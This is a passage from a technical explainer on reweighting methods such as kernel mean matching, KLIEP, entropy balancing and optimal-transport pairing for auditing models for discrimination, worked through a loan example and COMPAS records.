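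They mainly wanted to find out how such errors affect a model trained on the weighted data. They call a learning method distributionally stable if a small change in the weights can cause only a proportionally small change in the model's loss on any example, and they prove that a large family of kernel methods has this property. A weighted refusal rate is more obviously stable, because moving 1% of the total weight from some people to others changes it by at most 1 percentage point.

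### How quickly the error shrinks

The theory closest to an audit comes from Yu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift*, who studied KMM as a way to estimate an average outcome in the target. They assume covariate shift, which is no obstacle when the outcomes are A's own decisions. If A's refusal-rate function $r_A$ belongs to the kernel's class, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the error is at most

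$$\big(1 + 2\lVert r_A \rVert\big)\sqrt{2\Big(\frac{\beta_{\max}^2}{m} + \frac{1}{m'}\Big)\ln\frac{6}{\delta}} .$$

In the loan example, this limit is 144 percentage points, which is uninformative because a rate can't exceed 100%. Guaranteeing an error below 5 points would take about 83,000 people in each group. Such limits cover the worst case, and typical errors are far smaller. In a simulation by Zaytsev and colleagues, a strict limit of this type gave an interval of plus or minus 5.2 for an outcome between 0 and 1, while a practical interval of plus or minus 0.14 contained the true value in every trial.

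The rate at which the limit shrinks is more informative than its size. When the refusal-rate function is in the kernel's class, the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ (for $n$ people in each group), so halving it takes four times as many people. For functions outside the class, Yu and Szepesvári obtain roughly

$$n^{-\theta/(2(\theta+2))},$$

where $\theta$ is larger the more easily functions in the class can approximate the refusal-rate function. At $\theta = 2$, halving the limit takes 16 times as many people.

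With a Gaussian kernel and a function that is continuous but not very smooth, the limit may shrink only like a power of $1/\log n$. Halving it could then mean going from 1,000 people to about a million. This result does not cover a hard cut-off, such as refusing everyone with a credit score below 600, because a cut-off is not continuous. Lending models often have cut-offs, so an auditor who knows of one should add "above or below 600" as a separate feature rather than rely on a smooth kernel to approximate it.

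Yu and Szepesvári also compared KMM with the plug-in method, which fits a model of A's refusal rates and averages its predictions over the target. In the loan example, both methods give $0.8 \times 20\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 26\%$. Their conclusion that KMM was superior, which *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) repeats, was based on comparing upper bounds on the error, and their bound for the plug-in method came from one particular way of fitting the model. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, fitted the model another way and found that both methods need sample sizes of the same order when the function is in the kernel's class. They accept that KMM often does better in practice, but the standard theory does not explain why.

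### The original experiments

Huang and colleagues tested KMM by training models on deliberately biased samples. In one demonstration, they fitted a straight line to data that followed the curve $y = -x + x^3$ with some noise. The training points centred on 0.5, where the curve is fairly flat, and the test points centred on 0, where it falls steeply. A line fitted to the unweighted training points predicted the test points very poorly. KMM gave more weight to the training points near 0, and the resulting line predicted the test points better than lines fitted with two other kinds of weights, including the true importance weights.

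They then ran 23 tests on standard datasets, with a cap of 1,000 and a very loose tolerance. In 13 of them, KMM gave a more accurate model than both unweighted training and weights based on the true sampling probabilities. The gains varied widely. On a set of German credit records, the test closest to the loan example, the error rate fell only from 28.3% to 28.0%. KMM brought no improvement on the smaller datasets, which they attribute to the loss of effective sample size.

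Cortes and colleagues got worse results two years later, using the original code. On four of nine datasets, models trained with KMM weights had larger errors than unweighted models. KMM had cut the error on Californian house prices by almost half in 2006, but in the later tests it raised the error by half. The two teams biased their samples differently and used different kernel widths and learning methods, so neither result disproves the other. They show that KMM can increase error even with settings that look reasonable. Cortes and colleagues knew of no principled way to tune those settings by cross-validation, because KMM gives weights only to the people in the sample it was solved for.

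In a 2009 book chapter on KMM, Gretton, Smola and co-authors reported the largest and most consistent gains when the fitted model was too simple for the data. A straight line can't follow a whole curve, so its fit depends on which part the weights emphasise. A flexible model could fit the curve everywhere, so weighting would change little.

This limitation doesn't apply to an audit of decisions, because the auditor is computing an average, which depends on the mix of people however simple or complex the lending model is. For the same reason, the 2006 and 2008 results are only indirect evidence about how well KMM works in audits.

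The Californian housing experiment by Zaytsev and colleagues is more relevant, because it measured errors in a weighted average. At the fairly strong shift, the unweighted average was wrong by 16.3 points, the average with the true importance weights by 6.5, and the average with KMM weights by 4.6. Estimated weights can beat the true ones because the true weights correct only the difference between the two populations, while KMM also corrects chance differences between the samples. If A's sample happened to have 45 clean records, the true weights of 2 and 1/3 would make it 83% clean, while KMM would give the intended 80%.

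### Large samples

The table $K$ has $m^2$ entries. For 100 applicants that is 10,000 numbers, but for 100,000 applicants it is 10 billion, which take up about 80 gigabytes. The running time of standard solvers also grows roughly with the cube of the number of applicants.

Merging identical rows is the best remedy when the features are few and coarse, because it doesn't change the answer. In the loan example, it reduces the number of unknown weights from 100 to two. With many numerical features, hardly any rows are identical, so the auditor has to approximate. The Nyström method compares everyone with a few hundred "landmark" people rather than with everyone else. With 500 landmarks and 100,000 applicants, the auditor computes only 50 million similarities. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) notes that researchers had hardly examined such approximations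 under covariate shift, although they are common elsewhere.

Another option is to split A at random into blocks and weight each block to the target separately. Ten blocks of 10,000 need a tenth of the storage in total, but each block's weights are noisier. Whichever shortcut the auditor takes, they can check the final weights against the exact MMD. That calculation still compares every pair of people, but it doesn't require storing the results or solving an optimization problem. Gitiaux and Rangwala's auditor uses a neural-network version of KMM instead.

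### Improvements from 2025 and 2026

To deal with poor overlap, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) developed *KMM-CP*, which includes a selective version of KMM that chooses weights for the target as well as for the sample. Each member of the target gets a number between 0 (leave out) and 1 (keep), and the user sets the smallest share of the target to keep. The method then drops the people whom the weighted sample can't match.

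They used it for conformal prediction, a technique that gives a set of possible answers with a stated probability of containing the right one. Their bound on the error in that probability has one term that grows with the MMD and one that grows with $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, so it accounts for both balance and precision. On all five collections of molecules they tested, selective KMM came closest to the stated probability. For one collection, a test of activity against HIV, its average deviation was 1.3 points, compared with 8.7 for ordinary KMM. But selective KMM made predictions for only half of the molecules, and it had selected the half that was easier to match.

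In an audit, this kind of selection is a form of trimming, and it can leave the result undetermined. In the earlier example, ten of A's applicants have a moneylender's mark that nobody in B has. If A is the target and selective KMM must keep 90% of it, the method drops those ten, and the gap is 4.4 points, the same as with ordinary trimming. If it must keep only half of A, B's applicants can match any 50 or more of the remaining 90 perfectly. The gap is zero if the method keeps 50 marked applicants from those 90, and 8 points if it keeps 40 with clean records and 10 with marks, though the MMD is zero in both cases. An auditor using this method should keep as much of the target as possible and list who was left out.

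Zaytsev and colleagues address a different problem, the usual theory's assumption that people are independent draws. Measurements taken close together in time or space tend to be alike, so a thousand of them hold less information than a thousand independent ones. The same could be true of loan applicants from a handful of branches. The correction estimates how much information is lost and widens the confidence interval to match.

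On ozone readings from American monitoring stations, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true average in 58% of trials, and corrected intervals in 97%. The correction was less successful for a model's average error at weather stations, where coverage rose from 50% to 71%. It also changes only the interval's width, so if the weights fail to balance the groups, the interval will still be centred in the wrong place.

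KMM is now used for other tasks too. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026), for example, uses it to estimate how valuable a dataset is for further training an existing model. Audits would benefit most from a reliable way to choose the kernel width and the cap from the data, which Zaytsev and colleagues list as future work.

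## Checking the weights and comparing other balancing methods

The best weights a solver can find under its settings may still leave the groups different. The weights capped at 1.5 in the previous section did, and they added 6 points to the corrected gap. The auditor can catch such failures without seeing any of the model's decisions. Ideally, a colleague withholds those decisions until the weights have passed the checks.

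### Checks on the weights

The simplest check compares the groups' weighted averages on each feature. Dividing the difference by the feature's standard deviation gives the standardised mean difference. *How balance and sample size impact bias* (2021) uses the common rule that a feature is balanced if this figure is below 0.1. For marked records in the loan example, this figure is 0.89 before weighting, 0.45 with the capped weights, and 0 with weights of 2 and 1/3.

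An audit can use a more meaningful limit than 0.1 by basing it on the refusal gap. If the groups' shares of marked records still differ by 5 percentage points after weighting, that difference can add at most 5 points to the gap, and it adds that much only if the model refuses everyone with a mark and nobody without one. An auditor who can tolerate an error of 2 points from any one yes-or-no feature can therefore require the weighted shares to agree within 2 points.

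Two groups can match on each feature separately but differ in how the features combine. Suppose that half of each group has high income and half has high debt. In B, all four combinations are equally common, with 25 applicants each. In A, 40 applicants have high income and high debt, 40 have low income and low debt, and 10 have each of the other two combinations. A model that rejects everyone with low income and high debt would then reject 10% of A and 25% of B. The auditor can detect such differences by coding each feature as 1 for high and −1 for low and averaging the product of the two codes, which gives 0.6 in A and 0 in B. Twenty features make 190 pairs, so a computer can check them all.

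KMM weights are chosen to make the MMD small, so a small MMD on the same people is weak evidence that the groups match. A better test is to split the target group at random, solve for the weights with one half, and measure the MMD between the weighted group and the other half. The MMD between the two halves shows how much to expect from chance. If the halves of B have 42 and 38 clean records out of 50 each, KMM matches A to the first half exactly, and A's squared MMD from the second half is $2 \times 0.08^2 = 0.013$, the same as between the halves. A much larger figure would mean the weights had failed to match the groups. It helps to repeat the test with a different kernel width.

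The auditor can also repeat the classifier check for overlap with the weights applied. In the loan example, predicting group membership from credit records gives an AUC of 0.70 before weighting, 0.60 with the capped weights and 0.50, which is chance level, with the correct weights. *Distributional Balancing with Machine Learning for Clinical Trial Augmentation Using Real-World Data* (Ke, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a related score, the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities of group membership, which is near zero when the classifier gives everyone about the same probability. Its classifier combines several types of model, which makes the test stricter.

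Next, the auditor should check how much weight each person has. A person's share of the group's total weight is the most that changing the decision about them can move the group's weighted refusal rate. For a clean-record applicant in A, that is 2 percentage points. If one applicant held 15% of the weight, the auditor should at least check that applicant's file for mistakes. The choice of which group to reweight can also greatly affect the effective sample size. In one example in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025), weighting 2,661 non-smokers to resemble 679 smokers left an effective sample size of 979, while weighting the smokers to resemble the non-smokers left only 144.

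The audit should separately list the people who receive almost no weight. If they have something in common, as the moneylender's ten customers did, the corrected gap leaves out a recognisable part of the group.

The check closest to the audit's purpose uses invented decisions. If the groups match exactly on the auditing features, any rule that depends only on those features must give a corrected gap of zero. The auditor can therefore invent several rules that a lender might use, apply them to everyone, and measure how far each gap is from zero. With the capped weights, refusing every marked applicant gives a gap of 20 points. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) similarly judges measures of balance by comparing them with the actual errors in simulated estimates.

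### What should stop the audit

The auditor should not look at the decisions if the imbalance in any feature, pair of features or invented rule exceeds the chosen limit. The same applies if the weighted group is clearly further from the held-out half of the target than the two halves are from each other, if a classifier can tell the weighted group from the target clearly better than chance, or if a few people have enough weight to reverse the result.

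The auditor can then try to fix the weights, for example by raising the cap, adding a product of two features or using another method. If no weights pass the checks, the auditor reports that the groups can't be compared on these features. The auditor can still report the raw gap and describe the people who have no counterparts. The audit can continue even if some people have almost no weight, as long as the auditor reports how the model treated them.

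All of this has to happen before anyone sees the gap. In the previous section, changing only the target and the cap produced gaps of 4, 6, 8 and 14 points from the same 200 decisions. An auditor who knows the gaps when picking the sample and the weights may sway the verdict without meaning to. *Outcome-blinded sample size re-estimation for externally controlled single-arm trials using baseline covariates* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in medical research, in which researchers summarise the differences between patient groups with a score chosen in advance and adjust the size of the trial while the outcomes stay hidden.

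Weights computed without using the decisions can also be reused for many outcomes, as Santra, Chen and Park point out in *Distributional Balancing for Causal Inference* (2026). An auditor could use one set for refusals, interest rates and loan sizes.

### Propensity-score weights

A propensity score is the probability that a person with given features belongs to a particular group. As the first section showed, the odds that a person with those features belongs to B rather than A give the importance weight. Analysts usually estimate the probability by logistic regression, in which each feature raises or lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount per unit. With one yes-or-no feature, this model is exact and gives weights proportional to 2 and 1/3.

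With more features the regression can have the wrong form, and a larger sample does not fix that. Santra and colleagues simulated two groups that differed in ten features and estimated a treatment effect whose true value was about 1. In one version, people with unusually high *or* low values of five features were more likely to be in the first group, a pattern that a logistic regression on the plain features can't represent. The results were:

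| Weights | Average error, 200 people | Average error, 1,600 people | 95% bootstrap intervals containing the truth, 1,600 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.33 | −0.33 | 53% |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.01 | −0.01 | 99% |
| Energy distance | −0.05 | −0.01 | 90% |

The energy distance is a form of MMD that uses $-\lVert x-y\rVert$ as the similarity, so it doesn't require choosing a kernel width. More data made the intervals from the misspecified logistic regression worse, because they narrowed around the wrong value. When the logistic regression had the right form, its average error was close to zero, but its estimates still varied slightly more than those from the Gaussian kernel.

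The choice of weights also mattered on real data. Santra and colleagues estimated how much taking part in a 401(k), an American workplace savings plan, adds to people's financial assets. Five kinds of MMD and energy weights gave between \$11,900 and \$12,800, and four machine-learning estimates of a different type gave almost the same range. Logistic weights gave \$444, far below the others, though the true figure is unknown.

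An auditor can add squares and products of features to the regression, or use a more flexible classifier. When there are only a few yes-or-no features, a propensity model that includes all their combinations gives the same weights as a table of counts, and KMM offers no improvement.

### Estimating the ratio directly

Small errors in a probability near zero become large errors in a weight, which is one reason to estimate the ratio itself. The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) models the ratio as a sum of non-negative functions of the features. As *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) sets it out, the method makes the average logarithm of the ratio in the target as large as possible while keeping its average in the other sample at 1. In the loan example, with $u$ for clean records and $v$ for marked ones, KLIEP solves

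$$\text{maximise } 0.8\ln u + 0.2\ln v \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.4u + 0.6v = 1,$$

and the solution is $u = 2$ and $v = 1/3$.

Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF) minimises the squared error of the estimated ratio instead. Apart from a constant, that error in the example is

$$\tfrac12(0.4u^2 + 0.6v^2) - (0.8u + 0.2v),$$

which has its minimum at the same two weights. *A Spectral Framework for Closed-Form Relative Density Estimation* (2026) notes that versions without constraints have a closed-form solution, so the computer needs no iterative search.

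Both methods produce a formula that gives a weight to anyone, whereas KMM produces weights only for the people in the sample. The auditor can therefore fit the formula on some people, score it on others, and use the score to choose the kernel width. With 100,000 applicants, KMM needs a table of 10 billion similarities, which both the formula and a propensity classifier avoid.

Hines and Miles (2025), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression*, tested twelve such estimators, though not KMM. They weighted one group to resemble a whole population on 20 features, then estimated an average whose true value was 1. The typical error, compared with using the correct weights, was 0.25 for KLIEP, 0.27 for uLSIF, and 0.03 to 0.08 for neural networks trained to learn the ratio. A network trained to predict group membership, with weights equal to one over the predicted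 probability, had an error of 0.82.

Auditors can still use classifiers despite that last result. To weight A to match B's mix, the auditor uses the *odds* of belonging to B. Hines and Miles prove that fitting a classifier for those odds in the usual way is a way to learn the ratio, and the network they trained that way had an error of 0.04.

*Nearest Neighbor Sampling for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) found that KMM and the paper's own method did better than the other methods, including KLIEP, when there were 5 or 10 features, even though KLIEP's kernel width was chosen by cross-validation.

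The largest comparison concerns training, so it is only indirect evidence for audits. In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) trained models on one population and tested them on another, using eight real datasets. Compared with no weighting, KMM raised accuracy from 59% to 70% on newsgroup posts but lowered it from 70% to 57% on Amazon reviews. KLIEP's accuracy stayed within a point of the unweighted result on every dataset. Lalou and colleagues attribute this to tuning, which often chose settings that made the weights nearly equal. In an audit, such weights would leave the corrected gap close to the raw one, and the balance checks would show almost no improvement.

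### Entropy balancing and kernel balancing

In entropy balancing, the auditor lists the averages that must agree, such as mean income, and the method finds the most even weights that make them agree exactly. It does not estimate a probability or a ratio. In the loan example, requiring equal shares of clean records again gives weights of 2 and 1/3. Because the weights are as even as possible, people with the same record never get weights of 4 and 0, as they can with KMM.

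Entropy balancing guarantees balance only on the listed averages. In the income and debt example, both averages already agree, so it leaves every weight at 1 and the gap at 15 points. If the auditor adds the product of the two features to the list, A's common combinations get a weight of 0.625 and its rare ones 2.5, and the gap falls to zero. KMM with a Gaussian kernel would find those weights without the auditor having to list the product.

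Entropy balancing tends to be more precise. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) explains that weights that balance a short list of functions usually give less variable estimates than weights that balance whole distributions. Entropy balancing is a good choice when the auditor has a few features, knows which combinations of them matter, and may have to explain the result to a court.

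Hazlett (2020) developed kernel balancing, which replaces the hand-written list with a set of functions that represents the kernel's class. These functions come from the same table of similarities that KMM uses. The method assumes that the average outcome, as a function of the features, belongs to that class. *How Balanced Should Causal Covariates Be?* (2025) describes a version that balances the largest patterns in the table exactly and chooses how many to include by estimating the bias that would remain. KMM instead reduces the total distance, which can leave a little imbalance in every pattern. Kernel balancing may therefore suit an auditor who wants exact balance on the main differences, but the auditor must still choose a kernel.

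### A test with clinical trial data

In September 2026, Ke and colleagues compared MMD weights with entropy balancing and propensity-score matching as ways to pick a clinical trial's comparison patients from a large outside database. They simulated 16 settings in which the trial had 500 or 2,000 treated patients with 10 or 20 features each. The database had 150,000 patients, a third of them from a population that only partly overlapped with the trial's.

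Their method discards database patients who look unlike anyone in the trial, then computes MMD weights and uses them to draw a sample of patients. With the energy-distance kernel, a classifier could hardly distinguish the chosen patients from the treated ones in any setting. Propensity matching and ordinary entropy balancing did worse, and entropy balancing deteriorated noticeably with 20 features.

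The discarding step also explained part of the difference, since entropy balancing improved a great deal when Ke and colleagues applied the same step first. The Gaussian kernel did well with 10 features but worse with 20, and it generally declined more steeply than entropy balancing with discarding. The Gaussian kernel also did worse than that method on data modelled on New Jersey births, but better on hospital records. The energy-distance kernel performed best on both datasets. For an auditor with many features, it is a strong alternative to a Gaussian kernel whose width is set by the median rule.

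The hospital test is the closest to an audit, because the groups were patients with different insurance: 1,000 on Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes, and 37,647 others. Ke and colleagues had enough patients to discard most of the larger group. A loan auditor doesn't have that many applicants to spare, and discarding them has the same drawbacks as trimming. The test also measured only how alike the groups became, so it doesn't show how accurate a corrected gap would be.

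### Pairs of people from optimal transport

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) looks for discrimination by pairing people across groups. It uses optimal transport to give each member of one group a counterpart in the other, keeping the total difference between counterparts as small as possible. The flipset contains the people who receive a different decision from their counterpart.

In the loan example, optimal transport pairs A's 40 clean-record applicants with clean-record applicants in B, and 20 of A's marked applicants with B's 20. It has to pair A's other 40 marked applicants with clean-record applicants in B, so the flips against A include differences due to credit records. Black and colleagues prove that the number of flips is the same in both directions exactly when the groups' raw rates are equal. Here, 20 more flips go against A than in its favour, which is the raw gap.

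If the auditor keeps only the 60 pairs with the same record, A has 18 refusals and B has 14 on average, a gap of 6.7 points. This gap is the 10-point difference among clean-record applicants multiplied by their two-thirds share of the pairs.

The main advantage of FlipTest is that someone can read the pairs. Black and colleagues tried it on Chicago arrest records, with a model deliberately made to rely on drug arrests, which were correlated with race. Of the 3,683 Black people whom the model marked as high risk, 1,290 had white counterparts marked as low risk. Only 4 of the 37,877 Black people marked as low risk had white counterparts marked as high risk. Drug arrests, the source of the planted bias, ranked first among the features that differed most between the 1,290 people and their counterparts.

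The imbalance between flips in each direction is stronger evidence here than the number of flips. The 1,290 people are about 3% of the Black people in the data, and in a separate test with two identical groups and a very complicated model, pairing errors alone flipped about 3% in each direction.

Exact optimal transport is also unstable, because a person's counterpart can change drastically when the rest of the sample changes. Black and colleagues therefore train a neural network to generate counterparts, which is steadier but requires running the audited model on invented people. Transport is also less suited to computing an average gap, because the usual transport distance between a sample of size $n$ and its population shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$ with $d \geq 3$ features. With ten features, halving this distance takes 1,024 times as many people, while halving the MMD takes four times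 as many. Auditors should use FlipTest to find cases worth investigating, and weights to measure the gap.

### Standard errors

Propensity weights have the simplest theory of uncertainty. If the true probabilities are known, the estimate is approximately normal in large samples (*Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials*, 2026). If they have to be estimated, the auditor can use the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on many samples drawn from the data with replacement. In Santra and colleagues' simulation with a correct logistic model and 1,600 people, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value 94.6% of the time.

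The bootstrap is less reliable for weights that minimise a distance. Such weights are often exactly zero, their lower limit, where the theory behind the bootstrap can fail. In the same simulation, the bootstrap gave 96.6% coverage with the Gaussian kernel but only 89.2% with the energy distance. Santra and colleagues recommend subsampling, which recomputes the weights on many smaller samples drawn without replacement. Its coverage was 96.4% for the Gaussian kernel and 98.0% for the energy distance, but its intervals were wider. In the 401(k) study, the Gaussian kernel's interval was about a third wider with subsampling than with the bootstrap.

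Propensity weights did not give narrower intervals, however. With the correct logistic model and 100 people, their bootstrap intervals were 7.6 wide, compared with 4.5 for the Gaussian kernel with subsampling. With 200 or more people, the widths were about the same. The reason to prefer propensity weights is that they need only the ordinary bootstrap, provided the regression has the right form and the weights pass the balance checks.

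## Running the audit on the rebalanced sample

Once the weights pass their checks, the auditor can examine the model's decisions. The simplest result is the corrected gap, which is 8 points in the loan example. An average like this can hide a small subgroup that the model treats much worse than the rest. It can also be zero because disadvantages to A in one subgroup cancel disadvantages to B in another.

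Gitiaux and Rangwala designed their auditor to find the subgroup with the worst disparity and describe the people in it. They hoped to help people contest decisions, since American case law puts the burden of proof on the person who complains. The method appears in a preprint and in a conference paper, *mdfa* (2019), which share most of their results.

### A definition based on ratios

Their definition starts with individuals. A classifier is $\delta$-differentially fair if, for all features $x$ and each decision $y$,

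$$e^{-\delta} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr[Y=y \mid S=s,\,x]}{\Pr[Y=y \mid S\neq s,\,x]} \;\le\; e^{\delta}.$$

At $\delta = 0$ this is conditional parity. In the loan example, the refusal rates for clean records are 20% and 10%, a ratio of 2, and the approval rates are 80% and 90%, a ratio of 0.89. The same 10-point difference looks large if the auditor counts refusals and small if the auditor counts approvals. The definition uses the worse of the two, so $\delta$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

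Gitiaux and Rangwala borrowed this form from differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Their version limits how much a decision reveals about someone's group, beyond what their features already reveal.

An auditor can't check this condition one person at a time, because with many features hardly any two people share the same $x$. *Multi*-differential fairness applies the same limits to subgroups. The auditor chooses a collection of subgroups and a minimum size $\alpha$, and considers only subgroups whose members with decision $y$ make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the sample. Without that minimum, a subgroup containing a single refused applicant would have an infinite ratio.

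A and B may have different mixes of people within a subgroup, so averaging over the subgroup brings back the problem of unequal features. The method therefore uses the odds weights from the first section, which give A 80 applicants with clean records and 20 with marked ones, the same as B. After weighting, an applicant's record doesn't help predict their group, so any remaining ability to predict it must come from the decision.

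### The measure γ

Gitiaux and Rangwala's measure combines the size of a disparity with the number of people it affects. For a subgroup $G$,

$$\gamma = \Pr[G,\,Y=y]\,\Big(\Pr[S=s \mid G,\,Y=y] - \tfrac12\Big).$$

The first factor is the share of the whole sample that is in $G$ and received decision $y$. The second is how far group $s$'s share of those people is above one half. For refusals in the loan example, with $s$ as group A, the results are:

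| Weights | Credit record | Refused, A | Refused, B | Share of sample | A's share of refusals | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 8 | 8 | 8% | 50% | 0 |
| None | Marked | 30 | 10 | 20% | 75% | 0.05 |
| 2 and 1/3 | Clean | 16 | 8 | 12% | 67% | 0.02 |
| 2 and 1/3 | Marked | 10 | 10 | 10% | 50% | 0 |

Without weights, the audit flags the wrong subgroup. A applicants account for 75% of refusals among marked applicants only because they make up 75% of the marked applicants. Among applicants with clean records, the model refuses A applicants twice as often as the others, but there are half as many of them, so both groups have the same number of refusals and $\gamma$ is zero. Weighting corrects both errors.

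When both groups have the same total weight, $\gamma$ is a quarter of the subgroup's contribution to the corrected gap. This is because $\gamma$ is half the difference between A's and B's refusals, measured as shares of the whole sample, and each group is half of that sample. The $\gamma$ of 0.02 for clean records therefore corresponds to 8 points, which is the entire corrected gap.

### Turning the audit into a prediction problem

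The auditor can calculate $\gamma$ for each kind of record when there are only two, but twenty features create too many subgroups to try one by one. Gitiaux and Rangwala instead turn the search into a problem that ordinary machine-learning software can handle.

Let $s$ be 1 for A and −1 for B, and let $y$ be 1 for a refusal and −1 for a loan. The product $sy$ is 1 for refused applicants in A and approved applicants in B, and −1 for everyone else. The auditor trains a classifier to predict this product from the auditing features, and the people for whom it predicts 1 form the accused subgroup. The weighted counts in the loan example are:

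| Credit record | Product is 1 | Product is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16 + 72 = 88 | 64 + 8 = 72 |
| Marked | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Predicting −1 for everyone is right for 92 of the 200 weighted applicants, or 46%. Predicting 1 for clean records and −1 for marked ones is right for 108, or 54%. The improvement of 8 percentage points equals $4\gamma$. Gitiaux and Rangwala prove that this relation holds for any subgroup in balanced data, so the subgroup with the largest $\gamma$ gives the most accurate predictions.

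The proof requires a balanced sample. Without weights, solving the prediction problem selects the clean records, with an apparent $\gamma$ of 0.05, but the formula gives 0.05 for marked records and zero for clean ones.

The number of people needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, so searching a million subgroups takes about twice as many people as searching a thousand. Halving the error in $\gamma$ takes four times as many. The computation is harder. Gitiaux and Rangwala show that auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning, which means finding the best predictor in a class that may contain no good one. For many kinds of subgroup this is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) uses a similar reduction for subgroups defined by a weighted sum of features. In practice, auditors use standard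 classifiers that may miss the worst subgroup, so finding nothing is weak evidence of fairness.

### Narrowing the search

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a badly treated subgroup from a larger group that contains it. In the loan example, predicting 1 for *everyone* is also right for 108 applicants, because the marked records split evenly. The classifier could therefore flag all of A's applicants, instead of only those with clean records, without losing accuracy.

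To break such ties, the method repeatedly adds a little weight to refused people from B and retrains the classifier. If their weight has risen by a fraction $e$, the counts for marked records are 20 against $20 + 10e$, so the classifier drops marked records as soon as $e$ is above zero. For clean records the counts are 88 against $72 + 8e$, so the classifier keeps that subgroup until $e$ reaches 2. In general, the classifier keeps a subgroup while its ratio of refusal rates is above $1 + e/2$, and each round removes the mildest remaining disparities.

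The search stops when the flagged subgroup falls below the minimum size $\alpha$, and the method reports the last subgroup that was large enough. In the loan example, that subgroup is the clean records, with a ratio of 2. A smaller $\alpha$ lets the auditor find disparities in smaller subgroups, but it also makes the search more likely to pick out a few people who had bad outcomes by chance.

### How leftover imbalance affects the result

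Estimated weights usually leave some difference between the groups, and that difference can change which subgroup the search accuses. Let $h(x)$ be the classifier's score, which is positive for people in the accused subgroup. Let $h_u$ be the score trained with the auditor's weights $u$, and $h_w$ the one trained with the true importance weights $w$. Gitiaux and Rangwala's bound is

$$|h_u(x) - h_w(x)| \;\le\; \frac{\kappa^2\sigma}{\lambda_c}\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}}\;\, G(u,w).$$

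$G(u,w)$ is the MMD between the sample under the two sets of weights. The true weights balance the groups, so $G(u,w)$ measures the imbalance left by the auditor's weights. The constant $\kappa$ limits the size of the kernel, $\sigma$ limits how quickly the training loss can change with the score, and $\lambda_c$ sets the strength of the penalty on complicated subgroups. The ratio under the root is the condition number of the kernel matrix $K$, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest.

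The proof has two steps. A small MMD limits the errors in the weights, but only up to a factor of $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, as the section on computing weights explained. Errors in the weights then change the trained score by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$, a result that comes from Cortes and colleagues. Multiplying the two factors gives the root of the condition number. (The printed lemma and its proof disagree about the constants, but not about this factor.)

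The condition number can make the bound useless. If 1,000 applicants have an average similarity of 0.5, and two of them have a similarity of 0.99 to each other, the largest eigenvalue is at least 500 and the smallest is at most 0.01. The square root of their ratio is therefore about 224 or more. With the other constants equal to 1 and a leftover MMD of 0.05, the bound allows the score to be wrong by 11, although classifiers of this kind are usually trained to give scores of about 1 and −1. A larger $\lambda_c$ would tighten the bound, but it would also flatten the score and make real disparities harder to find.

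The method's neural network produces the weights, and the eight outputs of its last hidden layer serve as the feature vector $\phi(x)$. If the kernel is the inner product of these vectors, as in the theory, the kernel matrix has rank at most eight. With more than eight people, its smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero and the bound is uninformative. The network also learns these features while minimizing the MMD, so the MMD could shrink because the features have lost information about the groups. An auditor should check the weights with a separate, fixed kernel.

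When the features are few and coarse, the weights can be computed more simply from counts, like the 2 and 1/3 in the loan example. Cortes and colleagues also analyse these weights, and one version of their error bound has no eigenvalues. That bound depends mainly on how many people have the rarest kind of record, and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number.

### Tests on synthetic data

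To test the method on a known disparity, Gitiaux and Rangwala simulated people with two features and altered a classifier so that it treated the groups differently inside a circle. There, everyone in one group received the decision in question, while a fraction of the other group was spared. They changed this fraction to vary the true $\delta$ from 0 (equal treatment) to 3 (a ratio of about 20). With 5,000 people and moderately different groups, the estimates of $\delta$ were unbiased. Different kinds of classifier, including a random forest, gave similar results.

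Gitiaux and Rangwala then compared three sets of weights while making the groups increasingly different. Weights that minimised the MMD gave unbiased estimates of $\gamma$ throughout. As the loan example would suggest, equal weights did not. The exact importance weights, known here because the data were simulated, also did badly, which Gitiaux and Rangwala attribute to their high variance. Variance alone wouldn't bias a simple weighted average, but a search picks whichever subgroup looks worst, and this can make random noise look like disparity.

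The test uses only two features, which makes it easy, and many audits involve more. The test is also hard to repeat exactly because the printed formula for the probability of belonging to a group gives values above 1 for some people.

### COMPAS

The main test on real data used the COMPAS records from Broward County described in the first section. The auditing features were age, prior felonies, the degree of the current charge, and juvenile felonies and misdemeanours. Gitiaux and Rangwala ran the auditor on 100 random splits of the data, training on 70% and measuring on the other 30%.

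For race, the average $\gamma$ was 0.024, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across splits. For gender, it was −0.0001, which is practically zero. These figures appear only in the preprint. Leaving out the juvenile records barely changed the result for race. With only prior felonies and charge degree, $\gamma$ was 0.027, but its standard deviation rose to 0.019, so this result is much less convincing.

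Both versions of the paper describe the worst-treated subgroup, and their figures agree:

| | All: African-American | All: others | Worst subgroup: African-American | Worst subgroup: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior felonies | 4.44 | 2.46 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Juvenile felonies | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Rated high risk | 14% | 5% | 6% | 2% |

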